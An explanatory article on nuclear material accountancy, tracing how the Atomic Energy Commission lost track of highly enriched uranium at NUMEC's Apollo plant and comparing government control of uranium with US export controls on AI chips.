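# Nuclear material accountancy, the missing uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania, and the tracking of AI chips

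## What are highly enriched uranium and AI chips, and why compare their control?

Nuclear material accountancy is the practice of recording how much uranium or plutonium a plant should hold, measuring how much it does hold, and explaining any difference. In the United States it developed at a time when the federal government owned all the enriched uranium in the country, from 1946 to 1964, while private firms held and processed much of it. More than 300 kilograms of uranium-235 went missing at one of those firms, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) of Apollo, Pennsylvania, and whether some of it reached Israel's nuclear weapons programme is still in dispute. Since 2022 the US government has been trying to keep another strategic input, the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), away from military and commercial users in China, but it does not own those chips.

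### Uranium-235 and enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight. According to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits one atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other atoms. Most power reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher concentration of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and enrichment is the process of raising that concentration.

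The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to sort them by weight, and the weights differ by little more than 1 percent. Most plants now use centrifuges. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it, a centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, which moves the heavier uranium-238 to the outside. The machine draws it off, leaving gas with a slightly higher share of uranium-235. The plant then passes that gas through a long series of further centrifuges. American plants of the 1950s and 1960s pushed the gas through porous barriers instead. A barrier separates the isotopes far less than a centrifuge does, so those plants needed many more repetitions.

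Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5 percent. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) starts at 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually 90 percent or more. Most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 5 percent. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant must remove 860 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 7 in 140. Removing another 105 brings the mixture to 20 percent, and removing 27 more brings it close to 90. This count ignores the uranium-235 that a real plant loses with its waste. According to NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, 70 percent of the effort goes into the step from natural uranium to 5 percent.

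A bomb needs a critical mass, enough material to sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass rises as the share of uranium-235 falls, and with low-enriched uranium it is too large for any weapon an aircraft or missile could carry. All HEU can be used in a weapon, according to NTI's *Nuclear 101*, but a bomb needs much more of it at 20 percent enrichment than at 90. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU as the approximate amount needed for one bomb.

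Getting highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium is the hardest part of making a nuclear bomb, and design and assembly are simple by comparison. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives this difficulty as a major reason international inspectors concentrate on tracking uranium and plutonium. A government that keeps count of its HEU therefore guards the step that stops most would-be bomb-makers.

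HEU is used in submarine reactors as well as in bombs. A submarine's reactor has to fit inside the hull and run for years between refuellings, and a high concentration of uranium-235 stores a lot of energy in a small core. The United States enriched uranium for its naval reactors to 97.7 percent, which is above weapons grade. The factories that made submarine fuel therefore handled material that could also have been used in bombs, and private companies owned some of those factories.

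### The Atomic Energy Commission and NUMEC

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s. It produced the material for weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated the companies that took part. It also owned the HEU that those companies worked on.

NUMEC was one of them. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents with a long introduction, traces the firm to 1957 and to Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had helped develop the reactor of the USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. The Apollo plant began making reactor fuel in 1959, and at its peak in 1973 it processed more than 700 metric tons of uranium in a year. The AEC leased HEU to the company, which made it into fuel and returned it in products to the government and its contractors.

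In early 1965, AEC inspectors found a significant shortage of uranium during a routine inventory at Apollo. The investigations that followed lasted into the early 1980s and involved both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, including the open file on Apollo. GAO reviewed the AEC's controls in 1967 and returned to the case in the 1970s. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, has also reviewed how the Commerce Department developed and carried out its export rules for chips.

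Mattson, who compiled the collection, is not neutral, since his book *Stealing the Atom Bomb* argues that uranium from Apollo armed Israel. The documents are the government's own, though, and he describes the evidence in them as strong but not incontrovertible.

### AI chips and the export rules

An AI chip is a data-centre processor used to train AI models or run them for users. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its output, and most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once, compared with a few on an ordinary processor, and developers of the largest models wire many thousands of chips together.

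Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips that the export rules cover. Contract factories known as foundries, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan, make the silicon, and packaging firms join it to memory. Computer makers then build the finished chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies, AI developers and smaller firms that rent out computing power by the hour. A chip can therefore change hands several times before anyone uses it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate's banking committee in December 2026 that this supply chain was very complicated, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside, and that no single company could stop it. The German market report *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) relays his testimony.

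American restrictions on AI chip sales to China date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, barred Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to Chinese customers without a licence. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries. The bureau revised the rule a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it justified the controls on the grounds that models trained on advanced chips can help to design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The revision covered more countries and set a presumption of denial for licences to send chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever that company would receive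 them.

The policy has since loosened in one respect. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, in exchange for paying the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the formal change on 15 January 2026. Officials now judge applications case by case for the H200 and other chips within a limit of 21,000 total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.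 Nvidia's more powerful chips remain off limits to Chinese buyers.

### Title, custody and knowledge

Someone who keeps their own car in their garage owns it, has it and knows where it is. When a company hires out a car, it keeps title, or legal ownership, wherever the car goes, while the customer has custody, or physical possession and control. The company knows where the car is when the customer collects and returns it. In between, unless the company has fitted a tracker, it relies on the rental agreement and the customer's word.

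Suppose the customer drives the car across a border that the agreement forbids crossing and sells it there. This is diversion, the removal of a controlled thing to an unauthorised user or use. The company still has title to the car, which entitles it to demand the car back, charge the customer for it and call the police. But the company cannot learn from its title that the car is gone. It finds out when the parking bay is empty on the day of return, and even then it cannot tell whether the customer sold the car or lost it in an accident.

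At Apollo the AEC owned the HEU and NUMEC had custody of it. To keep track of the material, the AEC relied on the company's records and on periodic inventories by its own inspectors. In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that this system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate and systematic attempt at diversion. The presumption of financial responsibility held, since NUMEC paid for the missing uranium.

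The government neither owns nor holds AI chips. The buyer owns the chip, and a data centre holds it, often the buyer's own but sometimes another firm's. The Bureau of Industry and Security learns about the chip from licence applications, reports it requires of exporters, and investigations. Its rules use the word "diversion" much as nuclear officials do. In November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it judged that goods sent there ran an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports of what they shipped, how much, where and to whom (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026).

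### The comparison and its limits

Apollo is a test of whether government ownership of a strategic input keeps it from being diverted. Ownership gives a government rights that an export licence does not, including the right to take the input back. The AEC had those rights over all the HEU it leased to NUMEC, and it still could not say where a large quantity had gone.

Baker studied nuclear treaties under which states inspect one another or admit international inspectors, and asked whether similar inspections could verify an agreement on AI. He concluded that, given substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states had managed in nuclear arms control. His cases do not include a government checking on government-owned material held by its own domestic contractor, as the AEC did at Apollo.

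Uranium in a fuel plant is a bulk material that workers dissolve, dry and grind. Some of it sticks to the pipes or leaves with the waste, so an auditor has to weigh, sample and estimate it. Chips are separate objects that can each carry a number, so an auditor can count them. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a kilogram that left Apollo in 1965 would be as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was then. Chips become outdated quickly, and by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Uranium also gives off radiation, which chips don't, and Baker thinks this radiation and uranium's rarity make it unusually easy to track.

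Unlike uranium for a bomb, AI chips can also be used from another country. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia over a network connection. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing power. This was legal until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP, roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centres that already rented out that much had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The requirement can therefore apply to chips that have been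 neither sold nor moved.

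## How did the Atomic Energy Commission keep track of uranium it owned but did not hold?

### From the 1946 Act to private ownership

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the AEC and called for government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction. For the next eight years, the government mostly held the material it owned. Enriched uranium and plutonium stayed in government plants and laboratories, and the firms that ran the plants worked under cost-type contracts, in which the government pays the contractor's expenses. Because the AEC directed the work, it could also tell these firms how to keep their accounts (General Accounting Office, 1967). They had to measure what they received, produced and removed, take physical inventories, and keep records detailed enough to show which part of a plant a loss had occurred in.

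The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private firms. They could now hold special nuclear material, the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium, under an AEC licence, but could not own it. Section 52 of the Act gave the government ownership of all such material and provided for compensating private owners. Congress reasoned that the government had to regulate others' use of United States property for the sake of defence and public safety. According to the notes to the US Code reprinted by CustomsMobile, licences for nuclear facilities also had to leave title to any special nuclear material with the United States at all times. Plutonium that a power company made in its own reactor therefore belonged to the government.

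The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act*, which President Johnson signed on 26 August 1964, repealed Section 52 and ended any title that the government held solely because of that section. Firms could now own the material, but they still needed the AEC's permission to hold it. The amended law, Public Law 88-489, kept a programme of government control over the possession, use and production of special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others".

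By mid-1967 the government had transferred ownership of very little nuclear material to private parties, and power companies did not have to own their reactor fuel until 1973. The HEU that NUMEC could not find in 1965 had come to Apollo as government property.

### One batch of uranium, out and back

In September 1962 the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, which was working on a nuclear rocket engine for the government, gave NUMEC a fixed-price contract to make material for the engine's fuel. A fixed-price contractor gets an agreed sum and bears its own costs. The uranium for this job passed through every stage of the AEC's system.

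NUMEC already had a licence, number SNM-145, for its Apollo plant. The AEC leased government uranium to licensed firms for commercial work and charged them rent, called a use charge, on its value. For government work, the AEC or one of its contractors supplied the uranium under the contract for the job. Early government contracts generally charged no rent and did not hold the firm fully responsible for losses. By the mid-1960s the AEC generally required firms to take full financial responsibility for losses under both arrangements. Most of the material at Apollo came under government contracts.

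NUMEC received about 1,013 kilograms of uranium-235 for the Westinghouse job, enriched to about 93 percent. It arrived as uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment plants. NUMEC delivered about 713 kilograms as finished product and owed the AEC the other 300. The contract gave it 180 days after the final delivery to recover the uranium from its scrap and return it in an acceptable form, or pay for it. NUMEC could hold the material free for the first 90 days. After that it paid 4¾ percent of the material's value a year, or about $570 a kilogram at the AEC's price of about $12,000.

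The shipper and receiver both signed a form for each transfer to show that they agreed on the figures. If they disagreed, they had to settle the difference or send it to a referee. As long as the two parties were independent of each other, their signatures gave the AEC a check on what entered and left the plant.

Inside the plant the AEC relied on NUMEC's own books. The rules for licensees were in Part 70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 70). The AEC's general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, described them in February 1966 in a letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. As the Atomic Energy Commission (1966) set them out there, a licensee had to:

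- keep records of what it received, held and transferred (section 70.51);
- report promptly any loss other than a normal operating loss (70.52);
- report its holdings as of 30 June and 31 December each year, within 30 days (70.53);
- report each transfer soon after it took place (70.54).

Part 70 did not prescribe how to record uranium as it moved from one room or job to another. Hollingsworth said that details suited to one plant would almost surely be wrong for another. The exception for normal operating losses also meant that the firm was the first to judge which losses were normal.

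This relied heavily on the bookkeeping of a complicated factory. According to the abstract of *Nuclear Materials Control in a Multi-Job Conversion and Fabrication Plant* (1967), by James Lovett of NUMEC, the plant usually had one or two large orders for highly enriched products, an order for several tons of low-enriched oxide, and a variety of small jobs. NUMEC had divided the plant into zones called material balance areas, each with its own account, and workers filled in a document when uranium moved between them. But a NUMEC official told the General Accounting Office that the foremen who collected these documents sometimes lost them or threw them away. During the Westinghouse contract, the company also took its physical inventories for the plant as a whole, so it could learn that uranium was missing but not from which zone.

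### The surveys

AEC staff visited the plant to carry out surveys, as the agency called them. They audited the records, reviewed the firm's internal controls, and weighed and sampled the uranium on hand. The AEC's laboratory in New Brunswick, New Jersey, analysed the samples. The New York Operations Office ran the surveys at Apollo until June 1962, when the AEC gave the job to the Oak Ridge office in Tennessee.

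Hollingsworth told the committee that the AEC surveyed fixed-price firms "to assure correct payment" for losses, and that any information on safeguards was incidental. At its own plants the AEC asked how large each loss was, what had caused it and where the material had gone, and it kept a close watch on waste streams and unmeasured scrap. It did not ask these questions at a firm that was going to pay for the loss anyway. In January 1966, headquarters sent its field offices guidance that allowed looser inventory control where the firm was financially responsible. The government owned the uranium in both kinds of plant, so ownership does not explain the large difference in scrutiny.

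AEC staff disagreed about what standard to apply. In 1962 a headquarters team judged NUMEC's internal control "extremely limited" and below the level the AEC required at its own facilities. The New York office objected that the team should have used generally accepted business standards. As far as the General Accounting Office could tell, no such standards existed for special nuclear material.

In early 1964 an Oak Ridge team found more uranium at Apollo than NUMEC was accountable for under some of its scrap contracts. A surplus suggests that uranium from one customer's job has ended up in another's. Oak Ridge wrote that NUMEC was mixing uranium from contracts that forbade it and that the AEC might stop supplying the plant, but the AEC did not carry out the threat. The General Accounting Office found that, over several years, a detailed survey would report serious weaknesses, the AEC would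 compliment the company on its progress after a brief follow-up visit, and the next detailed survey would find much the same problems. In October 1960 the AEC told NUMEC to set up controls that would show where losses occurred, and it was still recommending improvements on that point in January 1967.

### The bill

The Westinghouse contract was due to be settled on 28 April 1965. NUMEC said it could not settle on time and asked to move the remaining uranium to another account with the AEC, which would have delayed the final accounting until NUMEC had processed its scrap. The AEC agreed on condition that it could first take a physical inventory and that NUMEC would pay for any losses. The inventory showed a shortage that NUMEC disputed, partly because the AEC had left out the uranium in about 700 used air filters.

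When the commissioners met Zalman Shapiro that August, they discussed drums of waste that NUMEC had buried. Shapiro said his company was responsible for recovering the uranium in them. According to the AEC's *Summary Notes of Meeting with Representatives*, the chairman suggested that in that case it would be appropriate to bill NUMEC.

In November 1965 NUMEC agreed to pay $1,134,849.34, the value of about 94 kilograms of uranium-235, within a year. It could reduce the debt by returning more scrap, and it returned about $301,000 worth. It ended up about 67 kilograms short and paid about $928,700 in cash, including use charges and interest. The General Accounting Office concluded that the arrangement had reasonably protected the government's financial interest.

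Settling an account in this way did not show where the uranium had gone. NUMEC had returned more uranium in total than it had received for the job, but about 67 kilograms less uranium-235. It must have included uranium from other jobs in what it sent back, or Westinghouse material must have become mixed with uranium of lower enrichment. The AEC could price the difference, but it could not tell from this contract's accounts in which job or year the loss had occurred.

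The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg (1966), told the Joint Committee that the most probable explanation was that NUMEC had consistently underestimated its process losses and passed the difference on from finished jobs to new ones. Suppose a firm loses 3 kilograms on one job but reports a loss of 1. It still owes the AEC the other 2, so it takes them from the next job's uranium. The first account balances, and the second starts 2 kilograms short. If the firm keeps doing this, the shortage grows unnoticed until a job ends with too little new uranium in the plant to cover it. Seaborg thought eight years of such losses had probably accumulated in the Westinghouse contract. He added that the AEC could not say "unequivocally" that no theft or diversion had taken place.

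### Why the AEC expected a bill to protect uranium

When the AEC drew up Part 70 in 1955, it considered making licensees meet rules on accounting and physical security as well as health and safety, but decided against it. It reasoned that licensees, as "prudent businessmen", would look after material that was valuable and that they would have to pay for if they lost it. It expected the criminal law to deter theft. Wilfully breaking the main prohibitions of the 1954 Act carried up to five years in prison, or a life sentence or death if the aim was to give a foreign nation an advantage.

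There were good reasons for this approach. Congress had asked the AEC to encourage wide participation in nuclear energy, and a detailed rulebook for every small fabricator would have got in the way. A plant manager also knows better than a distant official where a process leaks, and a charge for losses gives the manager a reason to fix it. At $12,000 a kilogram, the uranium-235 in HEU cost more than ten times as much as gold, which then had an official price of $35 an ounce. Four other companies in the AEC's comparison lost between 0.28 and 0.61 percent of the uranium-235 they received, against 1.21 percent at NUMEC. Companies could therefore keep losses fairly small under this system, though liability did not make every firm equally careful.

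The arrangement assumed, however, that the firm wanted to keep the uranium. AEC staff acknowledged this presumption of honesty when they briefed the commissioners on 14 February 1966, and they described how it could fail. According to the minutes in Mattson's collection, a shipper colluding with a foreign government could theoretically send more material abroad than the company's records indicated. Both parties signing the transfer form would then want the same false figure, and the AEC would be comparing its own books with reports written by the dishonest party.

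The staff proposed telling Congress that the AEC had no evidence or suspicion of diversion but could not rule it out. Seaborg's letter of the same date took that position. He also wrote that the AEC did not think an FBI inquiry was warranted, because it had no evidence or suspicion that anyone had broken the law. Yet until the special survey of November 1965, the AEC's surveys at Apollo had served mainly to work out what NUMEC owed. The threat of prosecution could do little to deter theft if the AEC was unlikely to notice it.

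### What a kilogram cost, and what it was worth

The letter to the Joint Committee valued the loss on the Westinghouse contract, then estimated at 61 kilograms, at $763,600. Mattson's summary gives $736,600, apparently because two digits were swapped. The $763,600 includes the value lost by the scrap still at Apollo, which had dropped from 93 percent uranium-235 to an average of about 16 percent. At $12,000 a kilogram, the missing 61 kilograms alone were worth about $732,000.

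At the same price, the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 needed for about one bomb cost $300,000. A government that wanted them for a weapon could not buy them from the AEC. It would have had to build an enrichment plant, as only a handful of states had done by 1965. The United States had spent about half a billion dollars on its first gaseous diffusion plant, at Oak Ridge, during the Second World War. That plant produced far more than one bomb's worth of HEU, so the two sums are not directly comparable. But a state that wanted only its first bomb or two could have paid ten times the AEC's price, $3 million for 25 kilograms, and still have spent a small fraction of the cost of a plant.

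A firm that lost a kilogram by accident had to pay the AEC $12,000. One that secretly sold a kilogram for more than that could report a process loss, pay the AEC and keep the difference. This incentive is not evidence that NUMEC did so. But NUMEC's payment is also little evidence of where the uranium went, since a careless firm and a dishonest one would both have paid.

The General Accounting Office called the 1955 decision the underlying cause of the AEC's failure to detect the loss in time or to explain it. When the AEC adopted the policy, it said it would consider other means if the policy proved inadequate. The auditors thought the repeated bad surveys should have been enough to make the AEC station a resident inspector at Apollo. In May 1966 the AEC reviewed the policy and decided to rely more on specific requirements for licensees. It approved the first of these in January 1967.

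## What does it mean when uranium is missing from the books?

The AEC told NUMEC that it was short of uranium after AEC staff compared the amount that should have been at Apollo with the amount they could find. Every plant that processes uranium makes this comparison, and the two amounts almost never agree, even when nobody has stolen anything.

### The material balance

A plant begins an accounting period with some uranium on hand, its opening inventory. During the period it receives more and ships some out as product. It also has known losses, which leave the process in waste, stack emissions or residue and which the plant measures or estimates. From its records the plant can work out how much should remain, the book inventory:

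book inventory = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − known losses

At the end of the period, staff weigh and sample all the uranium they can find. The total is the physical inventory, and subtracting it from the book inventory gives the inventory difference:

inventory difference = book inventory − physical inventory

eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, the government's online text of the rules for American plants, has the same equation but groups shipments and measured losses together as removals. Older documents call the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF. A positive difference means that the plant has less uranium than its records imply, and a negative one means that it has more.

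Accountants need to balance total uranium and uranium-235 separately. On NUMEC's Westinghouse job, only the uranium-235 balance showed a shortage.

After each physical inventory, the plant corrects its books to match what staff found and starts the next period from that amount. Once the plant has recorded a loss, it therefore no longer appears in the current account and can be seen only in the list of past differences.

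### Why the two figures disagree

Plants calculate the amount of uranium-235 in a drum of powder from several measurements. A technician weighs the powder and sends a small sample to a laboratory, which measures how much of the powder is uranium and how much of that uranium is uranium-235. The weighing, the sampling and both analyses each introduce a small error. Scrap is much harder to measure than clean product, because the contents of a drum of used filters and broken pellets vary, so a small sample may not represent the whole drum.

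Some uranium is missing from the books because it is stuck in the plant's pipes, equipment, walls and floors. Powder settles in ventilation ducts, solutions leave a film inside tanks, and spills soak into concrete. This stuck material is called holdup. In a new plant it can build up for years, and the books show a shortage in each accounting period while it does. When workers later clean out or dismantle the equipment, they find the uranium and the books show a gain. Staff can estimate holdup from outside the equipment because uranium-235 gives off gamma rays that pass through pipe walls, but the estimate is rough. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting*, held in 1983 for nuclear officials from around the world, covered instruments for measuring holdup, waste and scrap.

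Uranium also leaves a plant in waste water, exhaust air, mops and protective clothing. If the plant records 60 kilograms of uranium in its waste when 80 left, the inventory difference rises by 20 kilograms. Seaborg thought such errors were the most probable explanation for the shortage at Apollo.

Other differences come from clerical mistakes, such as counting a container twice, swapping two digits or entering a shipment in the wrong period. Government agencies have also put entries in the wrong category. In August 1977 the NRC and the Department of Energy, which ran the government's own nuclear plants, published inventory differences that did not match the figures they had earlier given to Congress. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) found that the main cause was the department's corrections to its original data. The department had deleted items that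 were not inventory differences and separated low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. It could not make that separation for its Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio from the data its contractors had submitted. The auditors said the changes raised questions about how reliable the figures were.

If a thief takes 5 kilograms of powder, the physical inventory falls by 5 kilograms and the records do not change. The accounts would look the same if the powder had settled in a duct. An accountant can rule out theft by finding the material, for instance by cleaning the duct, but a failed search does not prove theft.

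The balance can also miss a theft. Suppose a plant discards 35 kilograms of uranium as waste, but an employee records 60 and steals the other 25. The book and physical inventories both fall by 60 kilograms, so the difference between them is zero.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They are in kilograms of uranium-235 and describe one accounting period at a large plant that handles HEU.

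| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 500 |
| Plus receipts | 10,000 |
| Minus shipments | 9,700 |
| Minus known losses | 60 |
| Book inventory | 740 |
| Minus physical inventory | 715 |
| Inventory difference | 25 |

The plant cannot account for 25 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses this term for the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms. Both amounts allow for what a bomb-maker would lose while converting and machining the material.

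Whether the shortage is alarming depends on the standard error of the inventory difference, which is the typical size of the combined error from the weights, samples and analyses. If the standard error is 20 kilograms and the plant lost nothing, about two-thirds of its inventory differences would still fall between −20 and +20 kilograms. About 11 percent would be 25 kilograms or more, so a difference of 25 is unremarkable.

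A recorded difference of 25 kilograms is just as likely if a thief took 50 kilograms, enough for two bombs, as if nobody took anything. After a theft of that size, the plant would record a difference of 25 kilograms or less about 11 percent of the time.

### How small a loss the accounts can reveal

An inspector has to choose how large a difference should raise an alarm. A lower threshold can catch smaller thefts, but it also causes more false alarms at honest plants. For example, an inspector might accept a false alarm in 5 percent of periods and want a 95 percent chance of detecting a given loss.

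If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, an honest plant's differences exceed 1.645 standard errors only 5 percent of the time, so the inspector sets the threshold there. When someone takes an amount L, the differences centre on L instead of zero, and 95 percent of them are larger than L minus 1.645 standard errors. To detect the theft 95 percent of the time, the inspector needs that lower edge to reach the threshold. With σ for the standard error:

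L − 1.645σ ≥ 1.645σ, so L ≥ 3.29σ

For a loss of 25 kilograms, the standard error can be at most 25/3.29, or 7.6 kilograms.

The invented plant, at 20 kilograms, falls far short of this. Its threshold would be about 33 kilograms, and the inspector would detect a theft of 25 only about 35 percent of the time. To raise that to 95 percent, the inspector would have to lower the threshold to about −8 kilograms and sound the alarm even when the plant seemed to have slightly more uranium than its books showed. The alarm would then sound in about 65 percent of periods with no theft. With the original threshold, the smallest theft the inspector could detect 95 percent of the time is about 66 kilograms.

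### Large plants and slow thefts

The 20-kilogram error is only 0.2 percent of what the plant received, so the plant's measurements are not careless. A plant that received 1,000 kilograms and measured equally well would have a standard error of about 2 kilograms, and a missing 25 kilograms would be obvious.

Random measurement errors partly cancel as a plant handles more containers, but consistent ones add up. Suppose a plant receives 1,000 containers of 10 kilograms and each measurement has a random error of about 50 grams. Some readings are high and others low, so the total is off by only about 1.6 kilograms. If the scale also reads 10 grams high every time, that adds 10 kilograms. Doubling the number of containers raises the random part to about 2.2 kilograms and the consistent part to 20. Some of the consistent error would cancel if the plant weighed its product on the same scale, but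 uranium often arrives in one chemical form and leaves in another, so staff measure it in different ways.

Theft in small amounts is harder still to detect. Suppose a plant has reduced its standard error to 7.6 kilograms and takes an inventory every six months. A thief who removes 25 kilograms in one period has a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. If he spreads the theft evenly over 12 periods, taking about 2 kilograms each time, his chance of setting it off in any one period is less than 9 percent, compared with 5 percent if he took nothing. He would probably set off at least one alarm over the six years, but a plant with no theft would also have at least one alarm in that time nearly half the time.

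Adding the 12 differences together brings the total loss back to 25 kilograms, but the errors accumulate too. If the errors are independent from one period to the next, the standard error of the sum is about 26 kilograms, and the chance of detection is only about 24 percent. If the same instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, the errors are not independent, and a plant with no theft can show a steady shortage that looks just like a steady theft.

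### Bulk and item accounting

These limits apply to bulk accounting, which measures powders, liquids and gases that nobody can count. Item accounting counts and identifies separate objects, each with its own number. A fuel plant uses both, since powder in a furnace needs measuring but a sealed can with a number and a recorded content is an item. An auditor who expects 740 cans and finds 715 knows that 25 are missing and can say which ones, however many cans passed through the store that year. A large store takes longer to check, so auditors often look at a random sample. If a thief has taken 5 of 100 cans, an auditor must look for 59 of the 100 to have a 99 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone. A count confirms only that a can is there. For its contents, the auditor relies on an unbroken seal and on the measurement that someone made before closing it.

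### The rules in force

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on states. Its goal for HEU that has not been in a reactor is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within about a month, because a state that had prepared could turn the material into bomb parts in weeks. No large plant can stop and clean out its equipment every month, so between full inventories inspectors make shorter visits and rely on seals and cameras. In most countries without nuclear weapons, the agency's definition of diversion covers the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to show that missing uranium went into a bomb, which no material balance could do. The IAEA promises credible assurance that states are keeping their commitments, and says that absolute assurance is not possible.

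The NRC's material accounting rules for companies are now in 10 CFR Part 74, while Part 70 still covers licensing. The accounting rules depend on how much material a company may hold and how enriched it is. NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) describes the three categories. The current limits for each, by weight of uranium-235, are as follows.

| Category | Typical material | Limit on the standard error | Longest gap between physical inventories |
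|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 kg or more in HEU | 0.1 percent of active inventory | 6 months |
| II | 1 to 5 kg in HEU | 0.125 percent of active inventory | 9 months |
| III | 10 kg or more in uranium below 10 percent enrichment, such as power reactor fuel | 0.125 percent of active inventory or 4.5 kg, whichever is larger | 12 months |

Active inventory is the sum of opening inventory, receipts, removals and closing inventory, leaving out any measurement that would appear more than once. A Category I plant must also investigate and report any inventory difference that exceeds both 300 grams of uranium-235 in HEU and three times the standard error.

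The invented plant would pass both tests. Its active inventory is up to 20,975 kilograms, so its standard error could be as high as 21 kilograms. The alarm would sound at 60 kilograms, and a thief who took a significant quantity would have about a 4 percent chance of setting it off. The threshold of three standard errors keeps false alarms very rare, but it also lets larger losses go undetected. With the standard error at its legal maximum, a plant's six-monthly inventory can detect a 5-kilogram loss 95 percent of the time only if the active inventory is below about 1,080 kilograms, which corresponds to receipts of roughly half a tonne.

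The regulations make up for this by requiring Category I plants to calculate smaller material balances more often. Under eCFR, the company divides its plant into unit processes, such as a single furnace or dissolving line, and measures what enters and leaves each one. Because little material passes through between tests, the measurement errors are small. The tests must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 5 kilograms within three working days if the material is ready for use in a bomb and one person could carry it off, and within seven calendar days otherwise. The company must also investigate any difference in a unit process that exceeds both 25 grams and three standard deviations, and look for patterns in successive results that might indicate a slow theft. For sealed items, it must check a random sample large enough to give a 99 percent chance of detecting losses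 that total 5 kilograms.

The 5-kilogram figure is a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantity. The NRC aims to detect a theft from a plant well before the thief has enough uranium for a weapon. *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting*, its 1995 guidance to these plants, explains why speed matters. Soon after a loss, employees still remember what happened, and the material is still there to measure again. Fewer containers have moved, and holdup has had less time to change.

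When an alarm sounds, the company must find the cause by the deadline in its NRC-approved plan or telephone the agency. It may close the case if it finds a clerical error, identifies another cause or confirms that it has lost nothing. If the estimated abrupt loss exceeds 5 kilograms, the company must in most cases suspend the related work, and it must notify the NRC within 24 hours. A company that discovers a theft must report it within one hour, but that deadline does not apply to an inventory difference. The law therefore requires the company to explain a shortage in its accounts but does not presume that it is a theft.

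Several of the requirements address problems that AEC inspectors found at Apollo. The people who keep the accounts must be independent of those who run production. Employees must sign for each transfer between areas with different custodians, and the company must keep control of the transfer documents. The company must also keep scrap from different customers apart until it has accounted for each batch. Scrap that staff cannot measure to within a standard deviation of 5 percent must generally go through recovery within six months of the end of the accounting period.

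### Why accounting needs guards, seals and cameras

Even a perfect test can reveal a theft only after it has happened, and in three working days a thief can take 5 kilograms of uranium a long way. Guards, searches and radiation detectors at the exits are meant to stop the material from leaving.

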